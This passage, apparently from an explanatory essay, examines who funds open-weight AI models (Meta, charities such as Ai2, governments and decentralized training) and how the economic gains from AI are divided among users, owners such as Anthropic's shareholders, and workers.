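The next generation, Llama 4, disappointed many people in 2025. Journalists reported that Meta was discussing whether to drop the largest version, Behemoth, and build a closed model instead. That July, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

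In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new laboratory, without publishing the weights, but said it planned to offer open versions eventually. The first open Muse model, Muse Glimmer, came out on 10 August with 30 billion parameters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). On the same day Zuckerberg asked for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

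On 15 October, Meta followed with a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents it as a tool for programming and other long tasks. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers linked together. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta gave the model extra safety training because others would be able to modify it.

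Safety may explain some of the delay. But Meta became cautious when it had fallen behind and was spending heavily to rebuild its AI laboratory, and it became enthusiastic again when Chinese companies were winning over the developers who had once used Llama. The advertiser in the example has only a small reason to prefer openness, so a change in competition can easily reverse its decision, as seems to have happened at Meta twice in about a year.

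Meta's new policy is also more limited than its old one. In 2024 the company published its best model straight away, whereas it released Muse Spark Open six months after the first closed Muse Spark.

### Can anyone rely on it?

*I argued with the father of open source for 2 years* (Siegel, 2026) recounts a disagreement in the 1980s between David Siegel, a computer scientist who co-founded the hedge fund Two Sigma, and Richard Stallman, who had the office next to his at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Stallman believed that everyone should be free to read, change and share software. Siegel thought that software would advance only if companies could keep their code private. After two years, Stallman persuaded him that software is a form of knowledge, which grows when people share it.

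Siegel now makes the same argument about AI. Free software became the basis of most of the internet, and a generation of engineers learned their trade by reading its code. He fears that nobody will learn from closed AI, while the methods are still far from settled. If scientists come to rely on AI, a few companies could also end up controlling much of science. A doctor who uses a closed model can ask it to explain a diagnosis, but its plausible explanation may not describe how it reached the answer. If the model gives a different answer next year, the doctor can't tell whether medical knowledge has changed or the company has changed the model.

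Publishing the weights solves only part of this problem. The doctor could keep an old copy and query it again, but nobody could check what data the model was trained on. Siegel therefore wants developers to publish the data and training code too. He also notes that companies have not promised to publish their most capable models in future, and he calls openness that they can withdraw "a favor" rather than a foundation.

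The comparison with free software has a weakness. Thousands of volunteers could each write a small piece of Linux cheaply on their own computers, but they can't build a frontier model piece by piece, because one very expensive training run produces all its weights together. Siegel partly accepts this. He expects the largest companies to keep the lead, but argues that most people don't need the very best model.

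His warning about promises is well founded. Alibaba publishes many Qwen models but has kept some of its strongest ones closed. DeepSeek plans to sell shares to the public, and its new shareholders may ask why it gives away its main product. A newcomer that publishes its models to become known has less reason to continue once it is well known. OpenAI's founders planned from the start to become less open.

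On the other hand, the companies have different reasons for publishing their models, so they are unlikely to all stop at once. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, but Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 less than two weeks later. Nvidia should have a reason to publish as long as it sells chips. A change in the law or a sharp rise in training costs would be more dangerous because it could affect all the companies together.

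No company can take back the weights it has already published, so users can rely on them, but they become outdated quickly. If every company stopped publishing, open models would fall another month behind for every month that closed models kept improving. Siegel proposes that governments, companies and charities fund open AI directly, with grants of computing power for researchers and a rule that AI built with public money is open by default.

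## Could governments, charities or volunteers pay for open development?

Governments and charities already fund some open AI development directly, as Siegel wants, but they spend millions of dollars while the leading companies spend billions. Volunteers have also contributed, mostly their time. None of these projects has reached the frontier, and lack of money is only part of the reason.

### EleutherAI and BLOOM

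EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted an open equivalent of GPT-3. They could collect text and write code in their spare time, but they couldn't afford the computers needed to train it. Google lent them some, and CoreWeave, a cloud company, later provided more. Their largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with 20 billion weights, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion.

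BLOOM, an open language model released in July 2022, matched GPT-3 in size. More than 1,000 researchers took part, mostly as volunteers, and the French state gave them about €3 million worth of time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but arrived two years later, and it generally did worse on English tests, partly because its training was spread across 46 languages.

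### Olmo, Apertus and K2 Horizon

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American charity, relied partly on European taxpayers to develop its first Olmo model, released in 2024. Some of the work ran on LUMI, a publicly funded supercomputer in Finland, through a partnership with the chip company AMD and the Finnish computing centre CSC, as *OLMo* (2024) acknowledges.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of the final training of the larger Olmo 3 model, which took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips. The model spent about 47 days learning to predict text and nine learning to reason and follow instructions. At $2 per chip-hour, this comes to $2.75 million, excluding research. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploration sometimes takes up 82% of a training effort. If that was true of Olmo 3, computing for the whole project cost about $15 million.

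Apertus is a model from Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts its training at about 6 million chip-hours on 4,096 chips. At Olmo's price per chip-hour, that would cost $12 million, though Apertus's chips are better and probably cost more to rent. By the rule of thumb that training takes six calculations per weight for each token, Apertus used about five times as much training compute as Olmo 3 and nearly twice as much as DeepSeek's V3.

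But Apertus is much weaker. Ettinger and colleagues compared it with Olmo 3.1, an earlier Abu Dhabi model called K2-V2, and one of Alibaba's open-weight models.

| Score (%) | Apertus 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 0.3 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 80.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 9.7 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.2 | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 |

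The mathematics score exaggerates the difference, because nobody had trained this version of Apertus to work through a problem before answering, but Apertus also knows less. Its developers had aims that a company might not share. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page says that they trained it on more than 1,000 languages and respected the wishes of website owners who did not want their text used. They had enough computing for a model like V3, so they mostly lacked good training after the first stage. They also lacked users. Blick's *Apertus 2.0* notes that large companies learn from masses of everyday conversations, while the Swiss team began to receive some only in September 2026, from people who agreed to share theirs through the privacy company Proton.

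Olmo is a better guide to what a charity can do. It scored 80.6% on the mathematics competition, about the same as DeepSeek's R1 eleven months earlier, and R1 itself followed OpenAI's o1. This suggests a lag of about a year, but one public test is weak evidence.

In September 2026 a public university in Abu Dhabi released K2 Horizon, a much larger model with 375 billion weights, of which it uses 23 billion at a time. Its developers describe it and the five smaller models released with it as the largest fully open release ever (WAM, *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon*, 2026). They wanted to show regulators that openness and good performance are compatible (CNA, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*). On a general index it scored 30 points higher than its predecessor (24/7 Wall St., *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points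 and Ships Its Weights Free*, 2026). If it matches the leading open-weight models, as its developers intended, it is probably only months behind the closed ones. But Cornelißen (2026), in *K2 Horizon*, found the promised training data still missing the day after the launch, so the "fully open" label was premature.

### Ai2 loses its leaders

Olmo was hard to fund despite its success. In March 2026 Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced that he was leaving because he wanted to work on the largest models. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told the Seattle technology news site GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace with technology companies was the best use of donations. Farhadi and three colleagues then went to Microsoft, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi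 and key researchers*. One of the three was Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led the work on Olmo.

Ai2's main donor is now a $3.1 billion foundation that prefers practical uses of AI to expensive frontier research, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. That preference is reasonable, because the foundation's whole endowment, if spent on computing, would cover only about three weeks of OpenAI's budget for 2026.

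Ai2 still has a public grant of $75 million, promised by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for open scientific models, and Nvidia added $77 million. The total, spread over five years, is slightly more than OpenAI's computing budget for one day. Ai2 argues that its computing produces more value because others can reuse the data, the methods and the failed experiments, which a closed company keeps to itself. This is true for researchers, but it is less clear that sharing helps Ai2 catch up, since companies can read its papers too.

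At the end of November, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. It also published copies of the models saved throughout training so researchers could study how abilities develop. A charity can afford this kind of work and a company has little reason to do it, but Olmicro is not a substitute for Claude.

### Training on other people's machines

If no charity can afford a large data centre, perhaps thousands of volunteers could combine their computers. The main obstacle is the time the computers would need to exchange data. In ordinary training, each chip works on different examples, and every few seconds, at the end of a step, the chips share the corrections they have calculated for the model's weights. For a model with 10 billion weights, each machine has to send about 20 gigabytes at each step. Special cables inside a data centre carry this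 almost instantly, but a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need 27 minutes.

In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed DiLoCo, a method that makes the exchanges much rarer. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps before the groups combine their changes. Suppose a step takes ten seconds. If the machines exchange data after every step, they spend more than 99% of the time waiting for the home connection. If they exchange data after every 500 steps, they wait about a quarter of the time, and compressing the data reduces this further.

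The company Prime Intellect used this method in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on three continents. Covenant-72B, from March 2026, probably came from the largest such run documented by then. It has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That implies about a seventh of the compute used to train DeepSeek's V3, which was cheap to train and already more than a year old.

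Few of the participants were volunteers in the usual sense. Training a model of this size with standard methods takes more than a terabyte of fast memory for each copy, while a good gaming computer has about 30 gigabytes on its graphics card. People who can take part therefore own or rent expensive servers and expect payment, which Covenant-72B's participants received in a digital currency. The method can pool computing power from around the world, but somebody still has to pay for it.

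### What SingularityNET did with its tokens

Goertzel tried the same source of money earlier. He founded SingularityNET in 2017 to run AI on a network that no single company owns, and that December it sold about $36 million of its own digital tokens in roughly a minute. This was more than the $25 million he estimated in 2010 that an "AGI toddler" would cost.

SingularityNET built a marketplace where developers can sell AI services, and it supports Hyperon, the successor to OpenCog, but it has not produced the artificial toddler. In Info-Tech's interview *Godfather of AGI on Why Big Tech Innovation Is Over*, recorded after GPT-5 came out, Goertzel said that researchers at his conferences now had small demonstrations of alternative methods, compared with almost none five years earlier. But these methods had not yet led to impressive products, and nobody had made them work on a large scale.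 He had spent much of the previous three years building software that would let people try them at that scale.

His explanation is that large companies keep improving what already sells. He gave the example of predictive coding, which trains neural networks piece by piece so that a model could go on learning after its release. Academic papers report that it often works better than the standard method, yet he knew of no big technology company with a team trying to scale it up. He may be right that these companies are neglecting something useful, but he also now accepts that AGI needs "a certain amount of scale", which his 2010 budget hardly allowed for.

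Much of the $36 million went to the marketplace and other projects, so it is an imperfect test of that budget. A token sale can raise more than many research grants, as this one did, but it also gives the organisation a second group to please, because buyers usually hope the tokens' price will rise.

### Public computers

Governments have mostly paid for computers and let researchers decide what to do with them. In January 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. A year later the National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot, partly with computing that Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies donated. The pilot divides its capacity among hundreds of projects. This is a sensible way to support university research, but it can't produce a frontier model, which needs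 thousands of chips working on one task for months.

The European Union has been more ambitious. By October 2025 it had chosen 19 "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to public supercomputers. It also planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and wanted to raise €20 billion for them from public and private sources. One gigafactory would be large enough to train a very good model. But the plan did not require anyone to train an open model there, and the companies that owned part of the gigafactories would want to rent out the chips.

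In the United States, the Department of Energy announced a machine of similar size, Solstice, in October 2025. Nvidia and Oracle are helping to build the 100,000-chip system for scientific research. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched the following month, is meant to connect the department's computers and data for AI-assisted science. Neither project's main goal is to produce an open general-purpose model.

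### What would $1 billion a year buy?

Suppose a government gave an open laboratory $1 billion a year and the laboratory spent all of it on computing. At the $2 an hour that Ettinger and colleagues assumed:

$1 billion ÷ $2 per chip-hour = 500 million chip-hours

This is about 57,000 H100 chips running all year, enough to repeat Olmo 3's final training more than 360 times. Changes in rental prices do not affect the programme's computing as a share of a company's, as long as both pay the same rate.

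| Company's computing | Yearly cost | What $1 billion would be |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research only, 2024 | $5 billion | 20% |
| Anthropic, 2026, if the second half cost the same as the first | $17.9 billion | 6% |
| OpenAI, 2026 | $50 billion | 2% |

The figures for 2026 make the programme look slightly smaller by comparison than it is, because they include the cost of serving customers. OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its computing budget on research in 2024. If it still does, $1 billion is closer to 3% of its research computing. On the other hand, a very large buyer of computing probably gets a better price than a government laboratory would.

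The laboratory could spend only part of the sum on final training runs. If that part were between a tenth and a fifth, as it was at most of the companies with known figures, it would come to $100 million to $200 million. Epoch AI's lowest estimate for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, falls within that range. So the money could pay for a final run at about the scale of a leading model from early 2025, and the laboratory could also draw on research published since then. Apertus is a warning that the result would also depend on whom the laboratory could hire.

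### A CERN for AI

Some people want governments to pool their money, as European states did in 1954 when they founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN runs accelerators that no university could afford, and its scientists publish what they find. It costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, so an AI laboratory with the same budget would be in roughly the position just described.

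The serious proposals are larger. In 2023 LAION, a German nonprofit that collects training data, asked for an international public facility with at least 100,000 chips to build open models and study their safety. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European institution that would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years. That is €10 billion to €12 billion a year, about a quarter of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026, and the money would also have to cover buildings and staff. It might be enough to compete, but public budgets rarely grow as fast as OpenAI's computing budget, which roughly tripled in a year.

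Slowness is probably the most serious problem. The American research resource took three years to go from an act of Congress to a pilot, while Elon Musk's xAI set up its first 100,000-chip data centre in about four months in 2024. A government that follows normal purchasing rules may receive chips that are already a generation old.

A government that pays for a model may also want to influence its answers, and the next government may cancel the project. Openness gives some protection, because people can inspect the model, change it and keep their copies. Private donors are not necessarily more reliable than governments, as Ai2 discovered.

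A large public laboratory would also attract spies. Spying would matter less if the laboratory published everything, since a thief would see the work only a few months early. But many people who want a CERN for AI also want it to study dangerous systems, and it would have to guard those as carefully as any company would.

Supporters' frequent reply that governments have paid for larger projects is no longer a good answer. The Apollo programme cost about $26 billion between 1960 and 1973, or more than $250 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are spending nearly three times that on capital projects in 2026 alone.

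Their better reply is that a public model can be useful without being the best. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, despite its weakness on important tasks. Imanol Schlag, one of its leaders, says Switzerland needs it because access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. Blick gives the example of June 2026, when Anthropic blocked access to Claude because of American export controls. A mediocre model that nobody can switch off is worth having in that situation. But it would do little to stop the company with the best model from becoming very powerful, which was Hibbard's main concern.

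### Hibbard's governments

Hibbard claimed in 2008 that democratic governments controlled more technological resources than anyone else and would win a race with an open design. His description of their resources was fair at the time. In May of that year Roadrunner, which IBM had built for a US government laboratory, became the first computer to perform a million billion calculations a second. Companies have since overtaken governments. Epoch AI estimated that companies' share of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

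His condition was that governments would need a broad public movement behind them demanding AI for everyone's benefit. He expected people to start one after some years of using talking computers and household robots. Instead, companies built very capable systems before most voters had tried a chatbot. Democratic governments have since bought AI from these companies, regulated them a little and paid for some research, but they have not competed with them to build it. The largest model presented as fully open came from Abu Dhabi, a monarchy.

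Hibbard was right that governments could afford open development, and they still can. The American federal government collects about $5 trillion a year in taxes, roughly seven times what the four companies are spending on capital projects. But Hibbard wrongly assumed that governments would choose to pay for it.

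## Who gains financially from a privately owned AI?

Hibbard expected the owners of advanced AI to become very rich while most other people lost their incomes. Companies did build the leading systems, so any profit goes to their shareholders. But people buy a product only if it is worth more to them than it costs, so customers gain too, sometimes far more than the seller.

### How buyers and sellers divide the value

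Customers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and the price, which economists call *consumer surplus*. The seller gains whatever it receives above its costs. This is *producer surplus*, the part that can reach shareholders.

Suppose an AI service has four possible customers, who would pay up to $100, $60, $30 and $10 a month. Serving each of them costs the company $5 a month. If the company has no rivals and charges everyone the same price, it makes the most by charging $60. Two people buy, and the company makes $110 a month after running costs. The customer who would have paid $100 gains $40, and the other buyer gains nothing.

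| Monthly price | Customers | Consumer surplus | Producer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (no rivals) | 2 | $40 | $110 |
| $30 (some competition) | 3 | $100 | $75 |
| $10 (strong competition) | 4 | $160 | $20 |
| $5 (many sellers of the same model) | 4 | $180 | $0 |

The last row shows roughly what happens when a developer publishes the weights and anyone can sell access to the model. All four people use it and receive the whole $180. Nothing is left to pay for the training, so the developer needs another source of income, such as advertising or chip sales.

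But a closed seller might earn more than it does at $60. If it knew what each customer would pay and could charge accordingly, it could take all $180. AI companies already do a little of this by offering free, standard and very expensive subscriptions.

### What innovators kept in the past

The best-known estimate of this division comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus, who calculated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society. His *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005) added estimates for major industries and again found that the share was tiny.

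Nobody can add up the value of every invention, so Nordhaus started with productivity growth. When businesses produce more with the same labour and capital, the gain goes either to customers through lower prices or to the innovators as profits above the normal return on capital. He calculated how large those extra profits would be if innovators kept a given share of the gain, and applied his equations to American non-farm businesses from 1948 to 2001. Innovators seemed to keep about 7% of the gain at first, and their share then shrank by about 20% a year as others copied them. At that rate, 7% becomes about 2% after five years and less than 1% after ten.

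A leading AI company might keep more than Nordhaus's 2.2%. That figure is an average over a whole economy, and a few companies, such as Microsoft, have surely done much better. His data also stop before Google and Facebook became large, and he counted only profits above the normal return. If a company builds $100 billion worth of data centres and earns an ordinary 8% on them, its owners receive $8 billion a year that his figure leaves out. This omission matters more for AI than for most inventions because AI needs so much equipment.

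AI companies' share of the gains could be smaller or larger than 2.2%, depending on how quickly competitors copy them. Open-weight models have usually caught up with closed ones within months, which is faster than the erosion Nordhaus found and should leave AI companies with a smaller share. But a company whose AI sped up its own research might stay ahead for much longer. Even a small share could be a lot of money. If AI eventually added $10 trillion a year to the world's output, 2.2% would be $220 billion a year.

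### What users think AI is worth

Most people pay nothing for chatbots, so their spending says little about how much they gain. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the share of people who accepted each amount, the team estimated that the average user would want $124.50 in March 2026, up from $98 in July 2025. With 115 million adult users, this gives:

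$124.50 × 115 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion a year

Users varied widely around this average. Half would have given up AI for about $11 a month, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the total would be only about $16 billion. Most of the surplus therefore belongs to a minority who value AI very highly. The true total could be higher, because 12% refused even $500 and the calculation caps each person's value at that amount. But people were answering an online survey and may not have known how they would behave if the money were real.

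Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare this surplus with the leading companies' worldwide revenue from consumers, which they put at $14.2 billion for 2025. That figure is rough because it comes from a mid-year forecast by the research firm Gartner, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. The comparison also overstates the companies' gains, because it counts all revenue as profit. Collis had earlier made the same comparison for 2024 and concluded that about 93% of the gains went to consumers.

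In a later update, Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* raised the estimate to $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, while the average value per user fell slightly.

The questions in these surveys were about losing every AI tool at once. No single company could charge users anything close to $124.50, because most would switch to a rival. If one company became the only supplier, it could take much of the surplus that users now keep because of competition.

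The surveys also leave out businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue. When a bank uses Claude to write software more cheaply, the bank benefits first, but calling it a "user" doesn't show which people gain. Its customers may get lower fees, or its shareholders higher profits, and some of the saving may come from employing fewer programmers.

### What open models could save

If competition leaves more of the value with customers, open-weight models should be much cheaper to use than closed ones. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tested this with OpenRouter price and usage data from May to September 2025.

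| | Closed models | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Average price per million tokens | $1.86 | $0.23 |
| Share of tokens processed | 79% | 21% |
| Share of revenue | 96% | 4% |

The open models scored about 90% as well as the closed ones on a test of graduate-level science. Competition explains much of the difference in price between them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek's V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was available through five channels, but all charged the same price.

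Nagle and Yue then calculated how much customers could have saved. For each closed model in each week of the summer, they looked for an open model that scored higher on a test and cost less. Where they found one, they assumed that all of the closed model's customers switched to it. Depending on the test and which open model they chose, spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a median of 70.6%. They applied the median to an estimated $35.1 billion market for 2025 and calculated savings of $24.8 billion.

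That total depends on large assumptions. OpenRouter handled roughly 1% of the market at most, and Nagle and Yue assumed that the other 99% looked the same. The market estimate starts with $8.6 billion for the first half of the year, a figure from a survey of technology managers, and assumes exponential growth after that. The simulation also assumes that customers care only about price and test scores. A company may have good reasons to pay more, such as reliability, legal protection or the cost of rewriting its software, and Nagle and Yue accept that such reasons must matter.

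The $24.8 billion would also be mostly a transfer from closed companies to their customers, leaving those companies with less to spend on training the next model. Since open developers learn so much from closed ones, later open models might be worse as a result.

Nagle and Yue also estimated that open models were already saving their users only $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, compared with the cheapest closed models that were at least as good. Closed companies sell cheap small models too, so a customer who wants to save money doesn't always need an open one. The estimate assumes that closed companies' prices would stay the same without open models, but these companies might charge more if they had no open competitors.

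Many OpenRouter customers have since switched to open-weight models, which by June 2026 handled 69.1% of the tokens that Tunguz, a technology investor, could classify. At 2025's average prices, those tokens would account for only about 22% of spending. Anthropic's sales also grew sharply over the same period, so evidently not all customers outside OpenRouter switched.

### What Anthropic's owners received

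Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 put a public price on its owners' gains. Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and that they closed at $97.17 on the first day, valuing Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. The company also raised $26 billion by selling shares privately to Google and six other technology companies.

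Anthropic's seven founders each kept between 237 million and 241 million shares, according to Financial Express's report on the prospectus, the document that describes a company to possible investors. Each also sold about 3.4 million shares, worth $280 million at the offer price. Amazon and Google held more than the seven founders combined, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*.

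| Owner | Shares | Value at the first day's close |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 1.9 billion | about $185 billion |
| Google | about 1.8 billion | about $175 billion |
| The seven founders together | 1.67 billion | $163 billion |
| Buyers in the public sale | 0.98 billion | $95 billion |

The table shows who owned the wealth in November. That will change if the founders give away 80% of their shares, as they say they will.

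Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* That is an average of $44 million each, but holdings varied widely. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites one estimate that about 2,800 employees had at least $1 million in vested shares, and another that 598 had at least $100 million. The estimates come from different firms and may not be fully consistent.

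Most of the increase in value came before the public could buy shares. The investment firm Menlo Ventures had invested about $1 billion since 2023, and its stake was worth more than $14 billion by the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Anyone who bought shares at $83 paid a price that already reflected expectations of enormous success.

### An $80.7 billion loss

In the same prospectus, the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, almost five times its revenue. The figures in TheWrap's *Anthropic Reveals $80.7 Billion Loss, $16.3 Billion in Revenue in IPO Filing* show that most of the loss involved no spending.

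| First half of 2026 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 |
| Operating loss | −0.7 |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar agreements | −72.4 |
| Everything else | −7.6 |
| **Net loss** | **−80.7** |

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may exchange the loan for 100 million shares. If the shares rise to $40, the note is worth $4 billion. Accounting rules make the company record the $3 billion increase in the value of what it owes as a loss, even though it has paid nothing. *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, explains that Anthropic had raised billions from Amazon, Google and others with such notes. When investors decided that Anthropic was worth far more, its reported loss grew.

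The revaluation made up about 90% of Anthropic's net loss. It reflects a real division of wealth among investors, not between investors and customers. Noteholders can get shares for less than they are worth, which leaves other shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Amazon and Google therefore gained a large part of what Anthropic recorded as a loss.

The $693 million operating loss is a better guide to the business than the $80.7 billion net loss. Anthropic spent about $1.04 for every dollar it received from customers. Excluding some expenses, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals $80.7B Net Loss*.

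### Cheap now, profitable later

On these figures, Anthropic's customers covered almost all of its costs, and investors paid the rest. OpenAI's investors contribute far more, since it lost about $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter. Some of the investors' money pays for research on future models, and the companies could cut that research if they only wanted to profit from current ones. Still, people who use today's models benefit from research that their payments did not fully cover, and users of the free versions pay nothing.

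Investors accept this because they expect profits later. As a rough calculation, suppose Anthropic's shareholders want their investment to grow by 10% a year, and in five years they expect the company to earn 4% of its market value annually, about what investors might accept from a large, established company. Its market value would have to grow from $1.75 trillion to about $2.8 trillion, and its yearly profit would then have to be about $113 billion. That is more than Anthropic's total sales, which were running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

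Anthropic could earn more without making customers worse off if many more people used AI and found it more valuable. It could also raise prices once customers had built their work around Claude and found it hard to leave. Ride-hailing companies such as Uber sold rides at a loss for years and later charged more. Open-weight models limit how far Anthropic could raise prices, as long as they remain nearly as capable as Claude.

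The investors may be wrong. If competition keeps prices near the cost of running a model, customers will keep most of the value, and people who bought shares at $83 may lose money. Today's small profits and today's share price are therefore both weak evidence of how much owners will eventually gain.

### Who holds the shares

When AI companies make money, most of it will go to people who are already well off. According to the Federal Reserve's figures on household wealth, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares and share funds, and the poorer half hold about 1%. If AI companies paid American households an extra $100 billion in proportion to these holdings, the richest tenth would get more than $6,000 per household, and the poorer half about $15.

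The Federal Reserve's measure leaves out shares held through workplace pensions, which spread ownership somewhat more widely. Many people with a pension already owned a little of Anthropic before the listing, because their funds held Amazon and Google. But Anthropic made up only about 5% of Amazon's value, or roughly $50 of every $1,000 in Amazon shares. Index funds, which were expected to buy about 28% of the public offering, will spread ownership further. Still, only people with savings can benefit from any of this.

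The gains to users look more evenly spread. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that people with higher incomes valued AI only slightly more than others did, and that having a college degree made no clear difference. How much people valued AI depended most on how often they used it.

Ownership is even less equal between countries. Foreigners hold roughly a fifth of American shares, but most of that fifth belongs to investors in other rich countries. Singapore's state fund GIC has reportedly invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares on behalf of fewer than 6 million people. India has about 250 times as many people and no comparable fund. An Indian student may benefit a great deal from a free chatbot, but very little of the profit from its paying customers will go to India.

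### What happens if AI replaces workers

Dividing the gains between customers and owners assumes that customers have an income. Most people earn theirs by working, so the division changes if AI can do their jobs.

Suppose an AI can do the work of a bookkeeper who earns $50,000 a year, using $8,000 worth of computing. If several companies sell such an AI, no employer will pay much more than $8,000 for that work. The other $42,000 goes to the employer at first, and to its customers if competition forces it to lower its prices. If only one company sells the AI, it could charge $49,000 and keep nearly all the gain, and the bookkeeper would still lose the job.

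Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), describe two ways AI can increase inequality. Innovators may earn large profits, and AI may change the value of labour, capital and land. The second effect can hurt workers even if innovators make no unusual profits. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that society becomes richer overall, so the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, but nothing guarantees that they will.

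How far income shifts towards owners depends on how easily machines can replace people. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). In a standard model of the economy:

capital's income ÷ labour's income = constant × (capital ÷ labour)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose capital receives 40% of all income and labour 60%, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is 0.5, capital's share falls to about 6%, because machines need people to operate them and people become scarce relative to machines. If σ is 2, capital's share rises to about 68%, and it approaches 100% as capital per worker keeps growing. Most estimates for past economies put σ below 1, which helps explain why two centuries of mechanisation didn't eliminate labour's share of income.

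The French economist Thomas Piketty warned that wealth would keep concentrating unless governments taxed it heavily. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue that he was probably wrong about the past, when more capital made workers more valuable, but will be right once AI and robots allow capital to do the work by itself. Nearly all income would then go to owners. Those who started with more and saved more would pull further ahead, and nobody could catch up by earning a good wage. Poor countries would also suffer, because many have grown richer by offering cheap labour to foreign companies.

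The argument depends on machines replacing people almost completely. If some necessary tasks still need a human, those tasks limit output, and wages for doing them may rise sharply. People may also still prefer human teachers, nurses and musicians even when a machine is just as good. This preference would preserve some wages, though it is hard to know how many jobs it could support.

Workers' total pay could rise even if their share of income fell. If the economy grew tenfold and labour's share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still rise by two-thirds. But growth does not guarantee that every worker gains. A bookkeeper whose work is now worth $8,000 is poorer unless better-paid work is available elsewhere or prices fall a great deal. Housing in particular might not get cheaper, because AI does not create more land where people want to live.

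Capital might also become so plentiful that it earns very little. If companies can keep building more chips and robots, competition should lower the price of the services these machines provide, which would benefit customers. This is a good reason to doubt that owners will earn ever higher returns on each dollar. But even a low return on enormous wealth is a large income, so the argument is less reassuring for somebody with no capital and no wage.

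### Someone still owns the chips

Publishing the weights would remove the profit from being the only seller of a model. In the bookkeeper's case, many companies could then offer the same AI, and its price would fall from $49,000 towards $8,000, a large gain for anyone who needs bookkeeping.

The remaining $8,000 pays mainly for chips, electricity and data centres, which also belong to private companies. These companies already receive much of what customers pay for closed models. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, some of it with Amazon and Google, its two largest outside shareholders. Nvidia was worth about $3.6 trillion when Anthropic listed, roughly twice as much as Anthropic. Open release would reduce the model developers' profits but could increase Nvidia's, as in the earlier example of the company that sells chips.

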